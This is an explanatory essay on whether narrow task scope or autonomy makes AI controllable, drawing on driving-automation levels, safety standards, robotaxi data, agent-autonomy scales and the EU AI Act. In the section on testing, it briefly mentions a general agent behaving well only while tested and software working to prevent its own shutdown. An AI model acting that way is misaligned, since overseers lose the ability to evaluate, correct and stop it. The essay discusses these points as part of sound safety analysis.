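# Is it narrow task scope or degree of autonomy that makes AI controllable? Evidence from automated driving

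## What does it mean to say that scope or autonomy makes AI controllable?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is controllable to the extent that people can foresee the limits of the harm it may do, notice when it goes wrong, and stop or correct it in time. Some people who work on AI say this depends on task scope, the range of tasks that a system can do or that its operators permit. They argue that if a system only drives, or only reads X-rays, its makers have a bounded job to study and test, and its mistakes should stay within that job. Others say controllability depends on autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person approving, supervising or standing ready to correct each action. In their view, any machine that acts on the world by itself is hard to control, however narrow its task.

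The choice matters for policy because a regulator who trusts narrow scope would readily approve single-purpose products and worry about general-purpose ones, while one who fears autonomy would ask who supervises a product, whatever it does. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risk rises with autonomy, as users supply less input and the software governs more of its own operation. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic took a similar view in its company policy, which put systems with even "low-level autonomous capabilities" in a class of significantly higher risk.

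### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a system for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". A chess program is one example. A general-purpose model can also have a narrow scope if its operator restricts what it is permitted to do. For example, a railway company may restrict a model to questions about train times, and the model's scope stays narrow for as long as the restriction holds.

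A narrow task can still take place in a varied setting. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for environments with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. Chess has fixed rules and 64 squares, whereas a car on a city street may encounter a mattress, a parade or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Driving is therefore a narrow task in an open-ended domain, which is why manufacturers also limit the roads, speeds and weather in which a driving system works. These limits define the system's operating domain.

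Software that handles refund requests can have different degrees of autonomy depending on the clerk's role, even though the task stays the same. It may look up the rules for a clerk who then writes the reply. It may draft replies for the clerk to approve one by one, or send them while the clerk watches and steps in when one looks wrong. Or it may send replies that nobody reviews. These arrangements correspond to four levels defined by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body: human support, human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies these levels to AI incidents and adds the rule that neither the person harmed nor an automatic check that runs on every output ever counts as the human in the loop.

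Autonomy can also mean something much stronger. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on AI ethics, distinguishes systems to which people cede significant control within some domain from systems that could form a "life-plan" of their own and revise it in the light of experience. Self-driving cars are autonomous in the milder sense, since a robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel, chooses its lane but not its purpose. Fears of a superintelligence that pursues goals of its own making assume the stronger sense. Building on the philosopher Margaret Boden, Wheeler treats autonomy as a matter of degree. In Boden's account, a system becomes more autonomous as its inner mechanisms owe more to its own experience and less to outside design, and as it becomes able to revise them itself.

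Mixing the two senses of autonomy causes confusion because official definitions differ. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an autonomous system as one that can change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention. A robotaxi hardly meets that definition. The paper itself defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction, which a robotaxi clearly has. The dispute about scope and autonomy in driving concerns only this milder sense.

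A system works in a closed loop when its outputs change the world in ways that affect its later inputs. Many times a second, lane-keeping assistance turns the wheel, the car moves, and the camera picks up the car's new position. A system works in an open loop when its outputs do not affect its later inputs. For example, a model that predicts a driver's next action from recorded video works in an open loop because its predictions, right or wrong, cannot change the video.

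Closed loops can be useful. A thermostat holds a room at a steady temperature because it measures the effect of its own heating, and *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that closed-loop systems may have desirable properties that their open-loop counterparts lack. A closed loop is also distinct from autonomy. Lane-keeping runs in a closed loop while the driver's hands rest on the wheel, and autonomy rises when the driver lets go, then looks away, then leaves the car. In work on language-model agents, such as *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), "open loop" can mean that an agent makes a fixed plan from its first observation and carries it out without looking again. Such an agent may still affect the world a great deal, so it gains none of the safety of a model that only predicts.

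Cruise control is a simple example of a controllable machine. Drivers know that it can change only the car's speed, they feel it at once if the car surges, and they can switch it off by touching the brake. Much writing on the loss of control over AI never says what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. This notion is broader than controllability, since people might get what they want without being able to steer a particular machine. But the paper's observation that control always belongs to someone also applies to controllability. The passenger in the back of a robotaxi may have very little control while the company that runs the fleet can still call every car off the road.

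### Four kinds of system

Scope and the kind of loop can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope** | An AI that reads mammograms for a radiologist | A robotaxi |
| **Broad scope** | A chatbot that only answers questions | A general-purpose software agent that runs programs, edits files and sends messages |

The boundaries between the columns are rough. A chatbot's answer shapes the user's next question, which creates a kind of loop, but the loop runs through a person who can ignore the advice. A system can also move from one column to another while staying in the same specialty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. When the second system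 gives a drug, it changes the patient's condition, which then becomes its next reading.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate autonomy and generality separately, each on a scale from 0 to 5. A robotaxi from the driverless-car company Waymo gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model that could operate software tools, gets 3 for both. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and both language models are long out of date. But the most autonomous of the three systems is also the narrowest, so we can't infer a system's autonomy from its scope.

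Their fourth case, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, gets 3 for autonomy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the worst it can do is lose a game of Go. The grid leaves out how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people, so it needs a separate entry for this.

### An accounting of harm

A simple product puts the pieces in one place:

expected harm = exposure × chance of error × chance the error is not corrected in time × severity

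Exposure is the number of situations in which an error could hurt someone. The chance of error is the share of those situations that the system handles wrongly. The third factor is the share of errors that neither a person nor a backup catches before they cause harm. Severity is how bad that harm is.

Some invented numbers show how the factors trade off against each other. Suppose that supervised cars meet a million risky situations in a year and make an error in one out of 10,000, or 100 in total. If the drivers catch 99 of those errors, one causes harm. If the drivers are removed and nothing replaces them, all 100 cause harm. To get back to one, engineers must either cut the error rate a hundredfold or build a backup as good as the drivers were. Both are possible, and the example shows only how large the improvement must be.

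Scope should act mainly on exposure and on the chance of error, since a system with one job meets fewer kinds of situation and its makers can test it more thoroughly in each. Narrow scope may also limit severity. Software that only reads mammograms, for example, cannot cause a car crash. Autonomy should act mainly on whether errors are corrected, because it removes the person who would have corrected them. It may also increase exposure, because machines that need no attendant can run for more hours, and the chance of error, because in a closed loop one small mistake may carry the system into a situation it handles worse.

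Car-safety engineers already divide risk in much this way. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, uses exposure, severity and controllability. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction and adds a fourth element, the probability of meeting conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues discuss an earlier model that multiplies exposure, severity and controllability, and they object that exposure depends on the driving system. A car that drives cautiously meets different situations on the same street than one that drives aggressively. The same objection applies to the product above. It is not a fitted model and cannot produce a forecast from guesses, but it helps sort crash reports by whether they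 bear on the error or on the failure to correct it.

In ISO 26262, controllability means the ability to avoid harm through timely human reactions, so the measure assumes a driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) specifies an average driver, in suitable condition and with ordinary training. From Level 3 of the industry's six levels of automation upward, controllability is generally rated C3, the worst rating, because the person in the car may be unable to exert any control. This rating follows from the definition, not from crash data, so it does not prove that autonomy destroys control. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls the use of the measure for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic".

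Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose replacing the driver with the vehicle's own backup when assessing controllability. They measure the probability that, after a fault, the car hands over to a fallback mechanism and reaches a safe state before a deadline. They distinguish the fallback that engineers designed from the one the car can achieve at the time, since a car built to pull onto the shoulder cannot do so when the shoulder is blocked. The third factor therefore includes corrections by machinery as well as by people. It also includes a pedestrian jumping clear, since the ISO definition allows for reactions by people near the vehicle. This is awkward because the jump prevents an injury but doesn't show that anyone had the car under control.

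### Driving as a test

Automated driving is one of the few technologies in which autonomy varies this much while the task stays nearly the same. Steering assistance and a robotaxi both have to keep a car in its lane and away from other people, but steering assistance works with a driver's hands on the wheel, while a robotaxi has no driver. Wheeler describes the pressure to move from one to the other as a dilemma: requiring a person's approval before the car acts defeats the car's purpose, but removing that requirement creates safety risks for which people are then accountable.

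The move is also well under way, and there are public records of it. Waymo operated in 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from California's utilities regulator showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that month, about 51,000 a day. Nearly half of Waymo's miles there are driven without a passenger. Miles are therefore a better measure of exposure to crashes than rides, because an empty car can also hit a cyclist.

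Assistance systems and robotaxis often use different roads, so a raw comparison of their crash rates doesn't separate the effect of autonomy from that of the surroundings. Because every car in the sample only drives, the records can show whether a narrow task is enough for control, but not directly how a broader task would affect it.

If narrow scope is what keeps a system controllable, giving it more autonomy on the same task should barely affect how well people can limit and correct its errors. Narrowing the operating domain should reduce harm substantially, even with nobody in the driver's seat. Serious crashes should cluster where a system operated outside the conditions it was designed for.

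If the degree of autonomy is what makes AI controllable, the share of errors that go uncorrected should rise as people supervise less, even if the task stays the same. Investigators should repeatedly find crashes that could have been avoided if someone had caught the system's error in time. Narrowing the operating domain should help little unless a person or backup system can still intervene.

Some results would count against the simple version of either view. Serious crashes by a narrow system on the roads it was built for would be evidence against the claim that narrow scope makes AI controllable. The claim that removing the driver must raise harm would be weakened if a driverless fleet had few injuries over many millions of miles. That record would not show that the fleet is controllable, because a system that rarely errs may still be hard to stop when it does. Harm might also peak in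 the middle of the autonomy range, where a person is officially in charge but has stopped paying attention, and neither the number of tasks nor a simple scale of autonomy would predict that.

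## What do the levels of driving automation measure?

Carmakers, regulators and journalists usually use a number from 0 to 5 to describe how much a car drives itself. The numbers come from J3016, a voluntary standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. SAE prepared the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SAE took most of the scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which had drawn up its own levels for a 2013 study of the legal consequences of automation. The levels still roughly specify who is supposed to be doing what, which a lawyer wants to know after a crash, although SAE describes them as technical rather than legal.

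No later edition has replaced the April 2021 text. That revision clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A further revision began in August 2023, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, but BSI's entry under the same title (2021) in the British catalogue still lists the 2021 text as current and under review. Regulators still rely on it. When the state vehicle regulator in California revised its rules for automated vehicles in 2026, it aligned its definitions of remote driver and remote assistant with the April 2021 edition, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

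### The work of driving

J3016 starts from the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of moving a car through traffic. The task includes steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other people with lights or the horn. It also includes object and event detection and response, which means noticing a cyclist or a red light, recognising what it is, and reacting to it. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave.

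SAE International describes driving as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop adjusts steering and speed from instant to instant, the next handles events and manoeuvres, and the outermost plans the trip. Level 1 automates part of the innermost loop, Level 2 automates all of it, and Levels 3 to 5 automate the two inner loops. Systems at all five levels therefore work in a closed loop, so comparing them may show what happens as people supervise less, but not the effect of closing the loop. A lane-departure warning, which only alerts the driver, would make a better comparison for studying that effect, but SAE leaves warnings out of the scheme.

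Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operating domain. A person may take over the driving, or either the person or the system may bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A robotaxi with a serious fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. A system that drives well may still be unable to do this, which is why SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions. A minimal risk condition does not guarantee a good place to stop, and depending on the fault and the road, the car may stop in its lane.

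If the person in a Level 3 car ignores a request to take over, or if the driving computer loses all power, the car may brake to a halt wherever it is. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as the system performing the fallback, so stopping in its lane when the user has fallen asleep does not make a car Level 4. Such a stop may still prevent a crash, and an assessment of harm should count it with the other corrections.

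The operating domain can combine many kinds of limit. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a system for slow traffic on well-maintained motorways in fair weather.

### The six levels

A level describes a feature of a car, not the whole car. The same vehicle may offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, and its driver may use all three on one trip. A feature is Level 1 or higher only if it does part of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control does not respond to other vehicles, so both are Level 0.

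| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches and responds? | Who is the fallback? | Is the operating domain limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0: No driving automation** | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| **1: Driver assistance** | Driver and system: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| **2: Partial driving automation** | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
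| **3: Conditional driving automation** | System | System | A person ready to take over | Yes |
| **4: High driving automation** | System | System | System | Yes |
| **5: Full driving automation** | System | System | System | No |

At Levels 1 and 2 the system detects some events and misses others, so the driver has to watch the road and step in without waiting for an alert. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must stay "receptive", which SAE International compares to hearing a telephone ring without having monitored it. When the person needs to take over, the system issues a request and keeps driving for at least several seconds, which may not be long enough. The person must also react to an obvious fault in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, even without a request.

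At Level 4 the person is a passenger and may sleep, because the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system works. A Level 5 car must handle any road conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, though it may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm.

### Two scales in one number

SAE treats the person's role as independent of ("orthogonal" to) the conditions in which a system works, called its operating domain. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, might work only at low speeds or at all speeds, and the driver's duties are the same either way. SAE nevertheless combines the two scales in one set of levels for simplicity. From Level 2 to Level 4, the person has less to do at each level. From Level 4 to Level 5, only the operating domain changes. An accurate description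 therefore gives both the level and the operating domain. SAE calls this combination a usage specification.

Some steps on the scale separate the effects of scope and autonomy better than others. Between Levels 1 and 2, the machine's scope widens because it takes on more of the driving task, while the driver continues to supervise. Between Levels 2 and 3, the driver stops supervising, but the limits on use also change. Level 3 and 4 features must monitor the limits of their operating domain and prevent use beyond them, whereas Level 1 and 2 features need not. If a Level 3 system had fewer crashes than a Level 2 system, these enforced limits might be the reason.

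The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the cleanest test of autonomy, because the driving task and the operating domain can stay the same while the fallback passes from a person to the machine. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 would change only the operating domain. We would learn less about task scope from it, since a Level 5 car still only drives, though under more conditions.

A driving system with more autonomy than another can have a far smaller operating domain. For example, a hypothetical Level 3 traffic-jam system might work only on a single 30-kilometre stretch of motorway, in daylight, below 60 kilometres per hour, while a Level 2 system might steer and control speed on almost any road with lane markings.

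Suppose a ladder lies in the road and neither system detects it. The driver of the Level 2 car should be watching and can brake. The person in the Level 3 car may be reading, and will get no request to take over because the system hasn't detected a problem. The Level 3 car may do better at roadworks. If roadworks lie outside both systems' operating domains, the Level 3 system has to detect this and prompt the person to take over, while the Level 2 system may drive straight in.

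If the Level 2 system makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and its drivers catch 99% of them, 10 cause harm. The same number cause harm, though at lower speeds, if the Level 3 system makes only 10 errors and nobody catches any. The levels specify who should have caught the errors, but to know which car is more dangerous we would need to know how many errors each system makes and how many are caught.

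### Who can overrule the car?

J3016 also covers what happens when a person wants the controls back. At Levels 1 to 3, the system disengages immediately on request. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay. A car in a tight curve may hand over gradually, and a car in a fast convoy may leave the convoy first, because a person might not be able to drive safely with such small gaps. Designers may also rule out manual driving to reduce the risk of a crash. A passenger might then have only an emergency stop lever, and could end the trip but not steer around an obstacle.

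A driverless car may still get help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the car continues to do all the driving. In SAE International's example, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

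In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. SAE counts that person as a driver and does not classify remote driving as automation. If a car with nobody aboard relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, its system is Level 3.

Remote assistance gives little protection against errors the car does not detect. In the case of the bag, the car stopped and a person corrected its judgement. If the car had mistaken a concrete block for an empty bag, nothing would have prompted it to request help. A company may monitor its cars in other ways, but a Level 4 label does not show whether it does.

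### Older scales of automation

Researchers had been grading automation for decades before J3016. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), described ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision. In the wording that later became common, the computer offers no help at level 1, a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

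At levels 7 to 9, the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ in what the person is told. SAE's scale makes no such distinction, even though people can hardly correct an error they never hear about.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades the automation of four functions separately, each from low to high: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A night-vision display automates much of the first function but leaves the driver to choose and carry out the action. Automatic emergency braking briefly automates all four, but SAE classes it as Level 0 because the braking is not sustained.

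The 2000 model gives each system a profile of how far each function is automated, so two systems may have the same overall degree of automation but different profiles. SAE's table also has separate columns for steering, watching and fallback, but it includes only six combinations. None of them has a machine doing all the watching while a person does all the steering.

### Are the levels a scale of risk?

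Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, warns in his *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) against treating J3016 as a safety standard or assuming that the technology must progress through its levels in order. A car can be Level 4 even if it drives badly, and Level 2 even if it has no means of checking that its driver is paying attention.

SAE International agrees with much of this. It describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers are names, like bus route numbers, and do not rank the systems. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The standard sets no requirements, and a system's level does not indicate how well it performs. The committee's chair, Barbara Wendling, told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021)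 that J3016 "is a convention" that could have been different but is at least comprehensive and coherent.

This reply is right about the definitions, but most people will not read them. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scheme, found that the media pass the scheme on to the public. Someone who reads in a newspaper that one car is at Level 2 and another at Level 3 will probably assume the second is better.

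A bigger problem with using the levels as evidence is that nobody measures them. SAE International says no set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on how the system is meant to work. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it and takes the wheel when necessary, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still officially the fallback. Sorting crash records by level therefore groups them by the supervision that designers intended, which may differ greatly from the supervision that took place.

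The California DMV explains that, under the state's revised rules, it does not have to accept a manufacturer's account when deciding whether a vehicle counts as autonomous. It may also consider demonstrations of the technology, reports from other agencies and media coverage.

SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands. It also discourages loose use of "control", since saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the car. The levels thus describe how the driver and the system divide the work of driving, not whether people can foresee, notice and stop the system's errors.

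### From cars to AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's scale to AI agents in general and made it one of four dimensions. An agent at level 0 can act only as the person in charge dictates. At level 1 it can carry out a single automated task, and at level 2 a range of tasks while the person stays ready to take control. At level 3 it performs most tasks independently but needs the person's input on critical decisions. At level 4 it performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances. At level 5 it performs all tasks without any oversight.

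In a car, the tasks are parts of one job, and the list is short and fixed. A general-purpose agent has no such list, so moving from one task to a range of tasks on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adapted scale is partly an increase in scope, which they mean to grade separately as generality. Their level 4 is also less strict than SAE's. A Level 4 car has to stop safely by itself when conditions change, whereas an agent at their level 4 returns to human oversight, which is closer to SAE Level 3.

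A third dimension, goal complexity, runs from having no goal to generating goals without limit. The fourth, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. In a simulation, an agent with constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact scores 1, 2 or 3. It scores one point more if it affects the real world through human intermediaries, or two points more if it acts on the physical world directly.

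By this arithmetic, a program with complete power over a simulated world scores 3, the same as a machine with a minor effect on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guides and accept that the weights may need adjusting. The same model can also get very different efficacy scores depending on the tools and environment its developers give it.

Waymo's robotaxi is high on autonomy but low on generality, and a profile that shows both makes it harder to mistake one dimension for overall risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also think that the dimensions interact. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent is robustly aligned (it reliably acts as people intend) and has tightly limited capabilities and effects on the world.

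Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* stays closer to SAE's idea and defines each of its five levels by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. At level 4, the user is an approver, who becomes involved only when the agent gets stuck or needs permission for something risky. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency.

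Feng and his colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since developers can make even a very capable agent ask before each step. Their levels share a weakness with SAE's, because a user who approves every request without reading it still officially counts as an approver. They also propose certificates that would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and environment. Such a certificate would serve roughly the same purpose as a usage specification for a car, whose level means little without the conditions that go with it.

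## Why might confining a system to one task keep it under control?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. Much writing on the dangers of advanced AI has instead imagined a single general agent that can pursue goals in any field and improve itself. In Drexler's model, one of the jobs is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task people want done without any single system having to do everything. Drexler also treats perception, planning and guidance in a self-driving car as services that parts of the car provide to one another.

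The case for narrow scope consists of four arguments, and his report contains most of it. The arguments concern different factors in the accounting of harm, and one may fail while the others hold.

### Fewer situations to test

Developers can test a single-purpose system more thoroughly before release, which Drexler thinks may be the most important advantage of products built for a specific purpose. They can also test its parts separately. A component that only labels objects has no goals that could lead it to behave differently in the laboratory, whereas a general agent with its own goals might behave well only while being tested.

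The amount of testing a system needs grows with the number of kinds of situation it meets. If a system fails with probability *p* in one kind of situation, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials without a failure to bring that chance under 5%, which takes about 3,000 trials (or about 3/*p* in general). At 3,000 trials for each kind, a system that meets 50 kinds of situation needs 150,000 trials, and one that meets 5,000 kinds needs 15 million.

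Narrow scope should lower the chance of error, because testers with a fixed budget can find and fix a larger share of the faults. It should also reduce the system's exposure to unfamiliar situations. But this reasoning assumes that somebody can list in advance the kinds of situation the system will face, which is much easier for a chess program than for a car.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, separates three things that testers might want to predict about a system: the fields in which it works, the kinds of things it does, and its actual outputs. The makers of a top chess program can be confident that it will only play chess, even though nobody can predict all its moves without being able to play as well as it does. With general-purpose AI, all three may be unpredictable. The language model GPT-4, for example, developed many abilities that its trainers did not intend or foresee.

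### An objective that people can state

Developers can say fairly precisely what a single-purpose system should do. Drexler observes that ordinary software has a limited purpose, range of actions and set of permissible side effects. Self-driving software drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. He thinks the criteria for judging it may be "relatively straightforward", but may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A robotaxi should reach its destination, obey traffic law and avoid hitting anyone. A system told to make a city prosper would need a criterion for whose prosperity counts, and people might still disagree about its success after seeing the results.

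A clear objective lowers the chance that a system does what its makers literally asked for instead of what they wanted. It should also help people correct errors by making them easier to recognise. For example, any bystander can tell that a car has run a red light.

Developers can confine a system to a task without formally defining the task's objective. Nobody has defined a good translation mathematically, yet developers build systems that only translate. As Drexler explains, the training examples, the scoring method and the limits on computing power define the task implicitly.

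### No skills for anything else

Drexler argues that optimising an AI system harder, by repeatedly adjusting it to raise its score on some measure, can make it less dangerous, contrary to what writers on AI risk have often assumed. He says this can happen if the task is bounded and the score penalises side effects and the use of computing power. Racing teams leave passenger seats out of their cars because the extra weight would slow them down. Similarly, an efficient translation system won't be able to plan routes, because that ability would use computing power without raising its score.

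Confining a system to one task should limit how much harm it can do, since it can't carry out a harmful plan that it has no means of forming. It should also make errors easier to correct. For example, lane-keeping software contains no model of how a driver might switch it off, so it can't work to prevent that.

The argument applies only to systems that developers build for one task. If a railway company restricts a general-purpose model to questions about train times, the model keeps its other skills, and a user who gets round the restriction can use them. Training a system on a single task doesn't guarantee that it will be narrow either. Aguirre points out that language models learn partly by predicting words, a task that sounds narrow, but that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting models are surprisingly general.

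### Failures that stay local

Narrow scope can limit the severity of a failure because the system has few connections to anything else. If a program that handles refunds goes wrong, a shop may lose money, but the town's water supply won't be affected. A robotaxi's worst ordinary failure is a crash, which may kill several people but not thousands. Drexler adds that distant or long-term effects don't help a system achieve an objective that is bounded in space and time. The system might still cause such effects by accident, but it wouldn't be working towards them.

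Damage is harder to contain when many machines run the same software. Drexler notes that developers can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and improve the whole fleet at once. A faulty update could reach every car the same way and might cause a great many crashes, though each would still be local.

A narrow task can also be very dangerous. Aguirre thinks an AI system with expert knowledge of virology should probably face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and only gives information. Confining a system to one task limits the kinds of harm it can do, which is reassuring only if the remaining kinds are mild.

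Drexler acknowledges that people could use bounded services to do harm or to build a dangerous general agent, and that interacting services might together start to behave like an agent. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he sees special risks in systems that can act flexibly in the physical world.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

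Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. He focuses on three properties of AI systems: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are high in all three, and he wants governments to block the most capable of these, at least until their makers can guarantee control over them. By this reasoning, narrow scope is one way to avoid the most acute risks, but so is low autonomy or limited competence.

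He is not very worried about systems that are autonomous but not general, though he doesn't call them safe. His list of the "least problematic" systems includes those that are autonomous but neither general nor highly capable, such as a program that bids in auctions. He proposes strict liability for makers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show that they were at fault. Makers of a "narrow and autonomous" system such as a self-driving car wouldn't face this enhanced liability, but the considerable regulation that already covers such a system would still apply.

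Aguirre also proposes tiers of safety standards, but it is less clear which tier a robotaxi belongs in. He lists autonomous vehicles as strong in autonomy but not in generality. For a system strong in only one property, he would require nothing before training. Before release, its developer might need official approval of a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough), depending on the risk. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register with a national authority, submit a safety case and undergo independent audits.

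Aguirre counts a system as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. He doesn't give autonomous vehicles as an example, but a robotaxi that drove as well as an expert would seem to qualify. It would then move to a stricter tier because it had become better at driving.

At every tier, Aguirre wants guarantees that limit what an autonomous system can do, each with a probability and a reason to believe it. He also warns that the three properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. In his view, narrow scope makes autonomy more acceptable, but someone still has to show that the limits hold.

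### A narrow task as a legal exemption

The European Union's AI Act treats a narrow task as a sign of low risk. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or the administration of justice, and gives their makers extra duties, including testing and risk management. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify by meeting any of four conditions, one of which is being intended to perform "a narrow procedural task". Software that files job applications by date might qualify, but software that ranks the candidates would not, because it influences whom the employer hires.

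A major revision of the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 added three paragraphs to Article 6 but left this wording unchanged, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended article in full. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, and must also register. The European Commission had proposed reducing the registration burden for such companies, according to the Council of the EU, but the amended article still refers to the obligation.

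The exemption depends only partly on how narrow the task is. One condition requires the task to be procedural as well as narrow. The other three are mostly about leaving decisions to people: a system may improve work that a person has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for an assessment. A system that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict their performance at work, is always high-risk, however narrow its task. When deciding whether to add uses to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it.

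Driving software couldn't use this exemption, which covers only the listed purposes. The Act has separate rules for AI that serves as a safety component of a product, and EU vehicle law sets most of the requirements for cars. Under one of the new paragraphs, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This test depends on the severity of a failure, so having a narrow task isn't enough to keep a system out of the category.

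The exemption shows what lawmakers expect of narrow tasks. Because the revision also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, there is little experience yet to show whether those expectations are right.

### Autonomy in stages

Utah regulators have allowed AI to prescribe drugs within narrow limits and with less supervision over time. In a pilot that began in December 2025, Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, but only if a human doctor issued the original prescription. The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

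The patient answers clinical questions, and if the software finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy. People oversee the early renewals, but Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software will eventually work by itself except on cases it refers to them. The software may not change a patient's treatment plan, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

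Suppose a regulator went further and let software issue new prescriptions for acne, but only from a short list of creams. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

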